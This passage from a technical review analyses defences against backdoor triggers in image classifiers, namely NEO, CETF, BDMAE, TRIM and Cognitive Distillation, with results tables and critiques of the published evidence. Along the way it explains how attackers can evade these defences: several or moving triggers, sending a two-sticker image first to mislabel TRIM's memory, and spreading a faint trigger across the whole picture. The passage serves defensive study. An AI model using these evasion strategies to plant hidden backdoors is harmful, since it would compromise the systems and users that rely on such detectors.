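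They also tested NEO against attacks designed with defences in mind, on digits and CIFAR-10, with 100 triggered images for each combination. NEO detected every triggered digit. On CIFAR-10 it detected 96% of triggered images when two different triggers led to the same class, 88% when they led to different classes, and 86% when the trigger was half transparent. These tests included no clean images, so they don't measure false positives, and a low threshold would have made NEO look better than it is.

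### Comparison with repairing the network

Udeshi and colleagues compare NEO with two methods that alter the network. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger, and the network is then retrained to ignore it. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that the network hardly uses on clean images. The comparison gives the attack success rate after each defence. A dash means there is no figure.

| Network | NEO | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning |
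|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.91% | 3.7% | – |
| Digits | 0.0% | 0.53% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 7.1% | – | 28.8% |

They conclude that NEO outperforms both, but the table does not fully support this. Two of the nine cells are empty, and on digits NEO ties with Fine-Pruning. The 3.7% for Neural Cleanse also seems to come from that method's own paper, since Zhou and colleagues quote the same figure from there. NEO and Neural Cleanse may therefore not have been tested under the same conditions.

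The 7.1% on traffic signs is for the flower trigger only. After NEO, the detector still labeled 39 of 547 flower-marked stop signs as "speed limit". It did the same for 79 signs with the yellow square (14.4%) and 70 with the bomb (12.8%). The detector also labeled 28 of the clean stop signs as speed-limit signs, so part of the remaining error is ordinary misclassification. Even the yellow square's 14.4% is half of the Fine-Pruning figure, so NEO probably still does better on this network.

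The comparison also omits how each defence affects accuracy on clean images. Each false alarm from NEO can cause a clean image to be mislabelled, while a repaired network may be slightly less accurate overall.

### Triggers that are long, repeated or moving

NEO counts a trigger as localised only if a square whose side is the trigger's longest extent covers less than a set fraction of the image. Udeshi and colleagues discuss fractions of up to 10%. A strip 20 pixels long and two wide covers under 4% of a 32 × 32 image but fails this test, because its square covers 400 pixels, or 39%. Such a strip could run along the edge of a road sign and look like tape. A square blocker big enough to cover it would also hide much of the sign.

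Two separate copies of a trigger don't fit the definition for the same reason, and they cause the difficulty for the deletion test described earlier with two stickers. Zhou and colleagues measured this on a face classifier with a circular British flag as the trigger, using triggered images that all fooled the network before NEO was applied. After NEO, 43.8% of the images with two flags still fooled the network, as did 81.5% of those with three. They attribute this to the fixed size of the block, which rarely covers all the flags at once. With a single flag of varying size, 9.67% still fooled the network, a lower rate than with Neural Cleanse, STRIP or Februus, so NEO tolerates some variation in size when there is only one trigger.

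Reusing a stored position rarely works if the trigger moves between images. In the 32 × 32 example, a 4 × 4 trigger has 29 × 29 = 841 possible places, and NEO's 8 × 8 blocker at its stored position fully covers 25 of them. If the attacker chooses a place at random each time, NEO fully covers the trigger in 25/841, or 3%, of later images, and partial cover is enough in some others. NEO confirms the trigger and corrects the label on the first triggered image, but almost every later attack succeeds.

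A trigger's position can vary without the attacker planning it. A sticker on a real road sign appears in different parts of the picture as a car approaches, unless an earlier step crops and aligns the sign. The assumption of a fixed position fits attackers who stamp the trigger on image files, or systems such as passport gates, where everyone faces the camera the same way.

The defender's obvious response is to repeat the search for every image. Zhou and colleagues probably did this, although they don't say so. They placed their flags at random positions, and NEO still reduced the attack success rate from 99.39% to 7.21%, which a single stored position could hardly have achieved.

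### Influential regions in clean images

Repeating the search exposes a weakness in the transplant test. Zhou and colleagues point out that the defender sets the threshold with randomly chosen crops, but NEO applies the test only to regions that changed the class when covered. These regions are more influential than typical crops, so some will pass a threshold that typical crops would fail.

NEO can mistake part of a clean image for a trigger. If the blocker is large enough to cover the top bar of a handwritten 7, the network might output 1. NEO then pastes the bar onto clean 1s, and many of them now look like 7s. NEO would confirm a trigger under either rule for counting changes, and its corrected label would be wrong. The same mistake can happen with German speed-limit signs, because many of them differ only in the number. If NEO covers the number on a "50" sign and the network answers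 "30", pasting the "50" onto "30" signs will turn them into "50" signs.

The evidence on how often NEO wrongly relabels clean images is contradictory. Udeshi and colleagues report eight false alarms in 450 for traffic signs and none for faces or digits. When Zhou and colleagues ran NEO on their own backdoored networks, clean accuracy fell from 99.97% to 73.69% on German traffic signs, from 95.52% to 81.68% on faces with a Trojan trigger, and from 93.30% to 72.11% on faces with flags. NEO can lower accuracy on clean images only by relabelling them, so it must have wrongly relabelled at least 26% of the clean traffic signs.

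Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method and don't state the threshold or blocker size they gave NEO, so poor settings may explain part of the gap. Another part probably comes from how many positions NEO tries on each clean image. In the streams that Udeshi and colleagues used, one image in ten carried a trigger, so on average about nine clean images came before the first triggered one. NEO searched those nine at up to 400 positions each and checked nearly all the other clean images at only the stored position. If five of the 625 positions on a clean image would produce a false alarm, a single fixed position hits one of them 0.8% of the time, while 400 random tries do so 96% of the time.

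The German signs also come in 43 classes, many of them alike, while the American detector distinguishes only stop, speed-limit and warning signs. That would make false alarms more likely in the German test even with the same number of tries.

The low false positive rates therefore apply after NEO has found a real trigger. Until then, NEO runs the full search on every clean image, and if the network has no backdoor, it never stops doing so. Udeshi and colleagues tested only backdoored networks with frequent triggers, so their results provide little evidence about NEO's behavior before it finds a trigger.

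After a false alarm at that stage, NEO stores the wrong position and stops searching. The rerun on German signs implies that each fully searched clean image has at least a 26% chance of causing a false alarm. At 26%, NEO would get through nine clean images without one only about 7% of the time (0.74⁹). Otherwise, it would be guarding the wrong part of the image when the first trigger arrived. A defender could reduce the risk by running the full search on known clean images beforehand and setting Λ_T above the shares their candidate regions reach. But on signs that differ only in a number, those shares may be as high as a real trigger's, and then no threshold would separate the two.

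## Guided search for the trigger region: evolutionary and autoencoder-based methods

NEO places a fixed-size blocker at random, so a failed attempt doesn't help it choose the next position. A guided search scores each region and uses the scores to decide where to look next. CETF (CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter), by Zhou and colleagues, scores rectangles of any size. BDMAE, the method in *Mask and Restore*, scores the cells of a fixed grid. TRIM, a 2026 method, uses a segmentation network to divide the image into pieces and tests those.

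### Evolving a rectangle

CETF begins with a Grad-CAM heat map. It keeps the area where the heat exceeds 0.7, draws the smallest rectangle around it and enlarges that rectangle. The threshold matters less here than in Februus, because the rectangle only determines where to search.

CETF then runs differential evolution, an optimiser that needs a score for each candidate but no gradients. A candidate is a rectangle described by four numbers: the row and column of its top left corner, its height and its width. CETF draws 40 rectangles at random, and in each generation it does the following for every rectangle u:

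1. Mutation: pick two rectangles u₁ and u₂ at random from the population and compute v = u + 0.3·(u₁ − u₂).
2. Crossover: build a new rectangle û by tossing a fair coin for each of the four numbers, taking it from u or from v.
3. Selection: score u and û and keep the one with the higher score.

For example, let u = (60, 40, 50, 50), u₁ = (70, 90, 40, 60) and u₂ = (50, 80, 60, 40). Then u₁ − u₂ = (20, 10, −20, 20), and 0.3 times that is (6, 3, −6, 6), so v = (66, 43, 44, 56). If the coin flips give û the row and height of v, then û = (66, 40, 44, 50), a slightly lower and shorter rectangle. It replaces u only if it scores higher.

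As the better rectangles survive, the differences between them shrink and the steps get finer. The search stops after 100 generations, or earlier if the best score has not improved for ten. In one run that Zhou and colleagues plot, it stopped after 11 generations.

### What the score rewards

The score, or fitness, of a rectangle u is

fitness(u) = 1000·flag(u) + 1000·flips(u) − s(u)²/S.

The first term is a deletion test. CETF covers the rectangle with the picture's average colour, and flag is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 otherwise. The second term is a transplant test. CETF pastes the rectangle's contents onto ten clean pictures, and flips is the share of them that the network then assigns to the suspicious picture's class. In the last term, s is the rectangle's area and S is the area of the whole picture. Doubling the rectangle's area quadruples the penalty.

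A picture of 160 × 160 pixels has S = 25,600, which gives these scores:

| Rectangle | flag | flips | Area penalty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 × 45, contains the trigger | 1 | 1 | 160 | 1,840 |
| 80 × 80, contains the trigger | 1 | 1 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 45 × 45, contains one of two triggers | 0 | 1 | 160 | 840 |
| 80 × 80, clean but important | 1 | 0.1 | 1,600 | −500 |

In the third row, the picture has two triggers, so covering one does not change the prediction and flag is 0. Pasting that trigger onto the clean pictures still changes their predictions, so flips is 1 and the rectangle scores 840. No clean part of the picture can score as high, since covering it leaves both triggers in place and pasting it has little effect. If the two triggers are close together, one rectangle around both may score higher, but only if it covers less than about 21% of the picture.

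The flips term also makes the search less sensitive to the choice of fill. If the fill is the picture's average colour and the trigger matches it, the deletion test fails, but the transplant test is unaffected because it uses the trigger's real pixels.

The rectangle earns 100 points for each of the ten clean pictures whose prediction it changes. Trimming it from 45 × 45 to 40 × 40 improves the score by only 60, so the search will cut away background, but not if doing so loses even one picture. If half the trigger is enough to change all ten predictions, the search favors the half, and the rectangle it returns may contain only a fragment of the trigger. A fragment is enough for detection but could be a problem for a defender who needs the whole trigger.

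If the best score is below zero, CETF accepts the picture as clean. Otherwise it pastes the best rectangle onto clean pictures and reports a trigger if more than half of them change to the suspicious picture's class. Using new clean pictures for this last step would be safer, because the search chose the rectangle that does best on the ten it used.

The penalty limits the rectangle less strictly in smaller pictures. A rectangle that passes both tests perfectly still scores below zero if it covers more than 28% of a 160 × 160 picture, or 20% of a 224 × 224 one. At 32 × 32, S is only 1,024, so a rectangle covering the entire picture can still score 976. In a clean picture of a traffic sign, a 22 × 22 square containing the face of the sign would probably make the model classify most other signs as that sign when pasted over them. It would then score about 1,770 and pass the final test. Zhou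 and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on signs of this size, so something else must have kept the rectangles small, most likely the Grad-CAM region. They say that CETF can work without Grad-CAM, but that seems doubtful for small pictures.

### CETF on signs and faces

Zhou and colleagues tested CETF on three networks, poisoning 10% of the training pictures in each case:

- A classifier for German traffic signs in 43 classes, at 32 × 32 pixels. Its trigger is a yellow 2 × 2 block in the bottom right corner.
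- A face recogniser at 224 × 224 pixels with a Trojan trigger, a square pattern that the attacker computes to excite chosen neurons.
- A face recogniser at 160 × 160 pixels whose trigger is a circular British flag 40 pixels across, placed at random in each picture.

Both face recognisers use 45,333 pictures of 526 people from FaceScrub. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean pictures, then the attack success rate.

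| Defence | Signs | Faces, Trojan | Faces, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% / 99.18% | 95.52% / 100% | 93.30% / 99.39% |
| Neural Cleanse | 99.74% / 0% | 95.54% / 7.63% | 92.04% / 6.49% |
| STRIP | 77.66% / 55.04% | 95.45% / 0.19% | 89.10% / 15.55% |
| Februus | 77.02% / 0.49% | 89.59% / 92.83% | 75.56% / 3.48% |
| NEO | 73.69% / 12.93% | 81.68% / 13.96% | 72.11% / 7.21% |
| CETF | 99.97% / 0% | 94.77% / 0% | 93.10% / 0.72% |
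| CETF, then retraining | 99.97% / 0% | 95.59% / 0% | 96.22% / 0% |

CETF loses at most 0.75 points of clean accuracy, while NEO and Februus lose between 6 and 26. Both NEO and CETF use a transplant test, but CETF counts only changes to the suspicious picture's class, and its clean pictures can come from different classes. Pasting the "50" that NEO can mistake for a trigger onto ten assorted signs is unlikely to make the model classify most of them as "50" signs. But with this test, CETF would probably miss a source-specific backdoor.

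On the Trojan faces, 92.83% of attacks still succeeded against Februus. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM, which did not highlight all of this fairly large trigger, so the part left in the image still caused the misclassification. CETF starts from the same kind of heat map and stopped every attack, partly because its task is easier. Februus must remove the whole trigger and return a corrected label, while CETF only needs to find a piece that is enough to cause the misclassification and then discards the image.

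The researchers ran all the rival methods themselves, and they tuned CETF on the same three networks they used for the comparison. With 10 rectangles instead of 40, between 7% and 15% of attacks got through, and with 30 or more, fewer than 1% did. The only comparable adjustment they report for a rival is retraining for 20 epochs with Neural Cleanse, because their dataset was small. The size of CETF's lead is therefore uncertain, although the improvement from 10 to 40 rectangles shows that the search itself matters.

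Separate tests of Februus in *Mask and Restore* support the complaint about thresholds. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger of one coloured pixel and heat maps from Grad-CAM++ (a later variant of Grad-CAM), a threshold of 0.6 held attack success to 0.9% but cut clean accuracy from 93.7% to 74.7%. A threshold of 0.8 kept clean accuracy at 90.8% but let 29.5% of attacks succeed.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number and size of the flags on 1,000 test faces. For the random sizes, they trained a new network on flags 10 to 50 pixels wide and high. The table gives the share of pictures that still fooled the network after the defence, counting only those that had fooled it before.

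| Flags in the picture | CETF | NEO | Februus | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 43.80% | 28.50% | 0.90% | 20.98% |
| Three | 0% | 81.50% | 50.90% | 0.30% | 41.17% |
| One, of random size | 0.38% | 9.67% | 20.80% | 15.66% | 12.75% |

Extra flags hurt the methods that have to cover or remove all of them, but they help STRIP, because several flags survive blending better than one, and they give CETF more targets. The fitness formula predicts this, so the result is more convincing than a comparison of scores alone. With about 1,000 pictures, zero successes is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

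### Retraining on the extracted trigger

Once CETF has found a trigger, the defender can paste it onto clean pictures, keep their correct labels and continue training, so that the network stops associating the trigger with the target class. Zhou and colleagues needed two pictures per class and three epochs to bring the attack success rate to zero on all three networks. They attribute a rise of almost three points in the flag network's accuracy to removing the backdoor, but the extra training on correctly labelled faces could also explain it.

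They obtained similar results by updating only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network. They also repaired networks with Input-Aware, blended, WaNet and SIG backdoors, but used triggered pictures they had generated themselves, so these repairs do not show that CETF can find such triggers.

### Scoring a grid with a masked autoencoder

BDMAE needs only the class that the network predicts, not gradients or clean pictures. It enlarges the picture to 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. A masked autoencoder pretrained on ordinary photographs can hide 75% of the patches and redraw them from the rest. The redrawn picture usually keeps its subject but not the trigger, because the trigger can't be inferred from the rest of the picture.

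BDMAE makes 25 redrawn versions of the image with different random masks, in five rounds of five, and computes two scores for each patch. The image-based score measures how much the redrawn patch differs from the original. For each round, BDMAE combines the redrawn parts into one picture and compares it with the original using SSIM, a standard similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The score is 1 − SSIM, averaged over the rounds. The label-based score is the share of the 25 masks that both hid the patch and changed the predicted class.

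Suppose the trigger fits inside one patch, and the class changes exactly when a mask hides that patch. About three in four masks hide it, so its label-based score is about 0.75. A clean patch's score increases only when the same mask hides both patches, so its score is about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. With only 25 masks, random variation can easily obscure this difference.

BDMAE widens the gap by making ten more masks based on the scores. It first keeps only the L patches with the highest scores, where L depends on how high the scores are overall. It then grows each mask from the highest-scoring patch until the mask covers half of these L patches. The choice of each new patch is partly random, but it favours high scores and, because most triggers are connected shapes, patches next to those already in the mask. If redrawing the masked half changes the class, BDMAE adds 0.05 to the score of each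 masked patch and subtracts 0.05 from each patch in the other half. If the class stays the same, it does the reverse.

In the example, the trigger patch gains 0.05 every time, because the update always raises the scores of the half that contains it. After ten masks its score has risen from 0.75 to 1.25, while a clean patch that is on the trigger's side half the time stays near 0.56. Clean patches beside the trigger tend to rise with it, which blurs the outline. The update also goes the wrong way if a mask hides part of a large trigger and the rest still works, because the class stays the same and the hidden part's score falls.

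Trigger size affects the label-based score even before this step. A 3 × 3 trigger in a 32 × 32 picture becomes 21 × 21 pixels after enlargement and touches between four and nine patches. If any visible piece keeps the backdoor active, a random mask disables the backdoor with probability about 0.75⁴ = 32% when the trigger touches four patches and 0.75⁹ = 8% when it touches nine. The CIFAR-10 tests in *Mask and Restore* fit this estimate. The label-based score alone did well on a one-pixel trigger and worse as the trigger grew. The image-based score alone missed the one-pixel trigger, but the average of the two scores worked at every size.

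The evidence that BDMAE locates the trigger correctly is indirect, consisting of example score maps and the network's predictions after the autoencoder has redrawn the high-scoring patches. In the maps, refinement concentrates the scores on irregular curves and on four separate checkerboards in the corners. In one picture of a dog, the trigger was a red line and a blue line, and the method removed only the red one, which was enough to restore the correct label. Refinement also widened the range of thresholds that worked, which eases the problem Februus has with its heat map.

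BDMAE also redraws parts of the real object in larger photographs. On 50 ImageNet classes with a 2 × 2 coloured trigger, the combined score cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.7%. The label-based score alone did better on both measures, at 0.3% and 76.5%. A network without a backdoor also lost accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, falling from 82.7% to 69.8% with the larger autoencoder and to 59.3% with the smaller one. *Mask and Restore* describes the effect on clean networks as minimal, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where the loss was under one percentage point, but not for ImageNet.

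Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, compared BDMAE with their own defence and confirmed that BDMAE handles ordinary patches. It cut the attack success rate to 0.66% on CIFAR-10, 0.30% on German traffic signs and 1.64% on ten ImageNet classes. The rate was still 16% on CIFAR-10 for a patch that the attacker had trained to survive changes such as resizing, and 97% for a faint Hello Kitty blended over the whole image, which leaves no separate region to find.

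### Testing the pieces of a segmented picture

TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation network, to divide the picture into objects, parts and patches of texture. It discards pieces larger than 25% of the picture, on the grounds that these are probably the subject or the background. Then it fills in each remaining piece from its surroundings, one at a time, and flags the piece if the classifier's prediction changes. Finally, it fills in all the flagged pieces together and uses the new prediction.

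This is a deletion test with better-shaped blockers, and it has no transplant test. TRIM therefore needs no clean pictures, but only the area limit protects a clean picture whose decisive feature is small. Clean accuracy falls by several points in most of the tests:

| Test | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 patch | 97.17% → 3.30% | 91.29% → 87.22% |
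| Ten ImageNet classes, 3 × 3 patch | 96.03% → 5.98% | 85.12% → 78.68% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 91.56% → 3.45% | 89.73% → 84.13% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in scattered parts | 88.21% → 2.03% | 86.45% → 84.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 98.12% → 16.34% | 90.56% → 86.03% |

Lowering the area limit from 20% to 10% raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 7.5%, even though a 3 × 3 trigger covers less than 1% of the image. The segmentation may sometimes merge the trigger with its surroundings, so that the limit excludes both.

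Some other figures should be read with caution. With 7 × 7 triggers on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.31% without a defence to 87.20% with TRIM, and it is hard to see how editing images alone could cause that. One of the five ImageNet attacks succeeded only 10.46% of the time before any defence, which is about chance for ten classes, so testing TRIM against it shows little. The published comparison covers three other defences (ShrinkPad, ZIP and FLARE) but not CETF or BDMAE.

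The two-trigger result is also surprising because a deletion test like TRIM's should flag neither trigger if each works alone. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a dominant trigger can hide a weaker one, and they do not claim that the result holds for all combinations of triggers. Perhaps the two triggers in their test did not each work reliably alone, or TRIM had already processed them separately.

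TRIM uses a separate network to compute a numerical description of each piece, which it stores with a label of benign or suspicious. When a later piece is similar enough to a stored one, TRIM reuses the label. After 1,000 pictures, it had to fill in and test only about 10% of the pieces on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point out that this memory can help when there are two triggers, since TRIM recognises the dominant one in later pictures and can focus on the other. But the memory can also preserve a mistake. If the first triggered picture has two identical stickers that can each trigger the backdoor alone, TRIM fills in one at a time, finds no change of class and stores both as benign. When a picture with a single sticker arrives, TRIM may reuse that label and skip the test that would have caught the sticker. An attacker who knew about the memory could send the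 two-sticker picture first.

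## Learning the smallest sufficient mask: Cognitive Distillation

Cognitive Distillation gives each pixel its own mask value and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent, so the region it finds can have any outline, whereas CETF, BDMAE and TRIM choose among rectangles, grid cells or the pieces of a segmented picture. Trying every mask is infeasible, because a 32 × 32 picture has 2¹⁰²⁴ of them even if each pixel is either kept or removed.

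### The objective

For an image x, Cognitive Distillation looks for the mask m that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m).

Here x′ = m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙δ is the masked image, and δ is the random colour that fills the removed pixels.

The network's output f(x) is a list of numbers. The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the output on the original image and the output on the masked image.

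The second term is the mask norm multiplied by α, so each pixel the mask keeps adds α to the loss. Removing 100 pixels lowers this term by 100α, so the best mask drops them unless this increases the mismatch in the first term by more than 100α. With α = 0.01, keeping a 3 × 3 trigger adds 0.09 to the loss, and keeping a 300-pixel object adds 3.

The third term, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring mask values, so a solid block scores lower than the same number of scattered pixels. Fong and Vedaldi used a similar penalty to prevent masks that fool the network. Huang and colleagues added theirs to make the masks smoother and easier to interpret, and the resulting masks outline the main object.

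Cognitive Distillation sets β to 10, but the paper doesn't write out the formula for total variation. A mask that keeps only a 3 × 3 block has 12 neighbouring pairs that differ by 1. If the software summed these differences, the block's penalty would be 10 × 12 = 120, while the penalty for keeping a whole 32 × 32 picture would be only 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.24. The search would then never isolate a small trigger. The published masks do isolate small triggers, so the software probably averages over the pixels, which reduces the block's penalty to about 0.12. Anyone reimplementing the method from the formula should check this first.

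### Matching the output instead of a class

The defender needs no class label because the reference is the network's own output. This helps most when the defender is cleaning a training set, where the attacker chose the labels on the poisoned images. But matching the whole output is harder than keeping the top class. Suppose a triggered picture of a cat gets scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 12 for plane, the target class. If the mask keeps only the nine trigger pixels, the scores might be 0, 0 and 12. The top class is the same, but the total mismatch is 5. Keeping the cat's 300 pixels as well removes the mismatch and adds only 3 to the penalty on mask size, so the best mask has a norm of 309 and looks like a clean picture's mask.

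If the original scores had been 1, 0 and 12, the mismatch without the cat would have been only 1, and the best mask would have kept just the trigger. The method therefore works best when the trigger also suppresses the evidence for the true class. This seems to be common, since Huang and colleagues found that masks for triggered images mostly shifted away from the main object, which suggests that the network was not using the object.

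Cognitive Distillation has two versions. CD-L matches the logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. CD-F matches the deep features, the output of the last convolutional layer. Averaged over 12 attacks and three datasets, CD-L had an AUROC of 96.45% on training images and CD-F had 92.66%. CD-L also had the higher average for each of the 11 attacks tested on CIFAR-10 training images.

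Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the deep features still contain information about the cat that the final layer doesn't use. CD-F has to reproduce that information too, so its masks for triggered images may keep more of the object.

### Running the method

The defender keeps the network's weights fixed and does the following for each image:

1. Run the network on the image and store the logits or the deep features.
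2. Give every pixel a free number θ and convert it to a mask value with a scaled tanh, such as m = (tanh θ + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random colour, build the masked image and run the network on it.
4. Compute the objective and its gradient with respect to every θ.
5. Update the θs with Adam, a common form of gradient descent.
6. Repeat from the conversion to mask values until 100 updates are done, then record the mask and its norm.

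The mask has one value per pixel, shared by the three colour channels. Where the value is 0.3, the masked image contains 30% of the original colour and 70% of the random colour, so the cognitive pattern is not always an exact copy of part of the image.

Adam scales each step by running averages of recent gradients. With its usual decay rates, 0.9 and 0.999, these averages draw on many past steps. Huang and colleagues set both rates to 0.1, so the averages depend almost entirely on the latest gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, each θ then moves by about 0.1 per step, almost regardless of the size of its gradient.

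The paper doesn't state the starting value of θ. If it is 1, the mask value starts at 0.88. A pixel whose gradient always favours removal then reaches θ = −2.3, or a mask value of 0.01, after 33 steps, so 100 steps are enough to remove a pixel completely.

Since the step size hardly depends on the gradient's magnitude, α mainly affects whether each pixel's mask value moves up or down. The random colour changes at every step, so the matching term may push a background pixel's mask value up at one step and down at the next. Suppose these pushes are of size 0.005. With α = 0.01, the penalty on mask size outweighs them at every step, and the pixel drops out of the mask. With α = 0.001, the random colour determines the direction, and the mask value may end up close to where it started.

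### Settings and image size

Huang and colleagues kept β at 10 in their main detection experiments, but changed α with the dataset and the version of the method:

| Dataset | Image size | α for CD-L | α for CD-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs | 32 × 32 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 224 × 224 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The mask norm is a sum over pixels, so the same object adds a larger penalty in a larger picture. With α = 0.01, an object that fills 30% of a 32 × 32 picture covers about 307 pixels and adds a penalty of 3.07. At 224 × 224, it covers about 15,050 pixels and adds 150. The logits don't grow with the number of pixels, so the optimiser would probably remove the object despite the resulting mismatch in the logits.

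The larger picture has 49 times as many pixels, so α would have to be about 0.0002 to keep the object's penalty at 3.07. Huang and colleagues lowered α only to 0.001. But their ImageNet networks had 200 classes instead of ten, and if the software sums the logit differences as the formula does, the mismatch also increases with the number of classes. This would offset some of the higher penalty. A defender can therefore use the pixel count for a first guess at α, but still needs to check the masks.

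The search for bias in CelebA's face attributes used different settings, with α = 0.001, β = 1,000, a learning rate of 0.075 and 300 steps. The resulting masks covered the part of the face that a person would associate with each attribute.

The README of the released code, *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"* (2023), confirms most of the main settings. Its example uses a learning rate of 0.1, a β of 10, 100 steps, an L1 norm and a mask with one channel. It calls α "gamma" and sets it to 0.01, the paper's value for CD-L on 32 × 32 images. This is easy to confuse with the paper's γ, which is the sensitivity of the detection threshold.

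A user who copied the example for 224 × 224 photographs would use an α ten times higher than the paper's. The README omits the tanh and Adam's decay rates. It also displays the cognitive pattern as the image multiplied by the mask, which makes the removed pixels black instead of filling them with random colour.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1, and a network outputs a single number. The first pixel is the trigger, and the other three form the object. The output is 10 if x₁ is 1, and 3(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) otherwise.

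To keep the arithmetic simple, the mask in this example keeps or removes whole pixels, removed pixels are set to 0, α is 1 and there is no smoothness term. The loss is then the mismatch plus the number of pixels kept. The output is 9 for the clean image (0, 1, 1, 1) and 10 for the triggered image (1, 1, 1, 1). The last column of the table uses a different network, in which the trigger works only if all four pixels are 1.

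| Pixels kept | Loss, clean | Loss, triggered | Loss, triggered, if the trigger needs all four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Pixel 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Pixel 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Pixels 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Pixels 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best mask for the clean image keeps three pixels, with a loss of 3. Removing one of them lowers the mask norm by 1 but changes the output by 3. The best mask for the triggered image keeps only the first pixel, with a loss of 1. The mask norms are 3 and 1, so a defender who flags small masks catches the triggered image.

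In the last column, two masks tie for the triggered image with a loss of 4. One keeps every pixel, has a norm of 4, and reproduces the output exactly. The other drops the first pixel, has a norm of 3, and gives an output of 9 instead of 10. The clean image's mask still has a norm of 3, so the triggered image no longer has the smaller norm, even though the trigger still works every time.

The example also shows what a bad α does. For any α above 0 and below 3, the first network gives a mask norm of 3 for the clean image and 1 for the triggered one. At α = 4, the penalty for keeping an object pixel exceeds the 3 it adds to the output, so the clean image's best mask is empty. The triggered image's best mask still keeps the trigger pixel, because removing it changes the output by 10. The norms are then 0 and 1, so a defender who flags small masks would flag the clean image and accept the triggered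 one. Above α = 10, both masks are empty. At α = 0, there is no penalty for keeping pixels, so any mask that keeps the first pixel is equally good for the triggered image, and its norm could be anything from 1 to 4.

### Making the network use more of the trigger

An attacker who knows about the method would want a backdoor like the one in the last column of the table. Huang and colleagues first tried enlarging the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. Detection got worse as the patch grew, but the patch evaded detection only when it was about as large as the main object, and a person would easily notice a patch of that size.

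They then added a penalty to the training objective. For triggered images, it pushed the gradient of the loss at every pixel towards the same small value, so that the network would respond evenly to the whole picture. The AUROC stayed above 80% for the patch attacks, the Input-Aware attack and the blended Hello Kitty attack. For the attacks that change an image's style, the masks got larger, but at most 40% of the attacks still succeeded.

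They conclude that such changes do not easily break the method. That seems fair for the style attacks. The evidence is weaker for the others, because CD-L had an AUROC of at least 99.8% on the ordinary versions with the same type of network, so a result of "above 80%" could mean a large drop. The change also didn't weaken the BadNets backdoor, which still worked 100% of the time.

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes a more successful attack. The attacker starts from a clean network and retrains only its last layer, so that it assigns some feature values between the target class and other classes to the target class. For each picture, the attacker then computes a faint change that moves the picture's features into that area. On the smaller datasets, the change alters no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The mask norms of clean and triggered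 pictures covered a similar range, so the norm did not separate them. This is probably because the change is spread over the whole picture, and no small part of it is enough to decide the prediction.

This attacker has to modify the network itself, while Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only poison the training data. Their assumption suits a defender who trains the network, but a defender who downloads a trained network can't rely on it.

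### Choosing α and β

Huang and colleagues tested α at 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They found detection was stable from 0.05 to 0.005 for every attack. This tenfold range gives a defender some room for error, but it is much narrower than the 49-fold difference in pixel count between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Dividing both ends of the range by 49 gives roughly 0.001 to 0.0001, so their ImageNet setting of 0.001 is at the upper edge.

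They also tested β at 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. Large values gave smooth masks and small values gave sparse ones, but detection hardly changed, possibly because a small mask has a low penalty even when β is large. If the software averages total variation over the pixels, the total variation penalty for the 3 × 3 block is about 0.12 at β = 10 and 1.2 at β = 100, both well below the 10.24 penalty for keeping the whole picture. β therefore mainly affects how readable the masks are.

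The α results are averages over several networks, which can hide differences between them. The individual scores are available only for α = 0.01 (CD-L) and 0.001 (CD-F). These are the AUROCs for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 training images:

| Network | CD-L | CD-F |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.73% | 94.88% |
| GoogLeNet | 96.34% | 81.92% |
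| PreActivationResNet-101 | 74.10% | 67.69% |

The backdoor used the same simple patch in all five networks and worked 100% of the time. CD-L's detection score averaged 94.03%, but it was much lower on the last network. One possible cause is that networks differ in the scale of their outputs, so the same α is a strong penalty in one and a weak penalty in another. Another is that the trigger may leave more of the true class's score intact in some networks, as in the cat example. Repeating the α test on each network would help distinguish these explanations.

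A defender can't choose α by AUROC, because computing AUROC requires knowing which images carry a trigger. Huang and colleagues suggest running the method on a few images and checking that the mask keeps the main object and removes most of the rest. Their CIFAR-10 masks met this test at α = 0.01.

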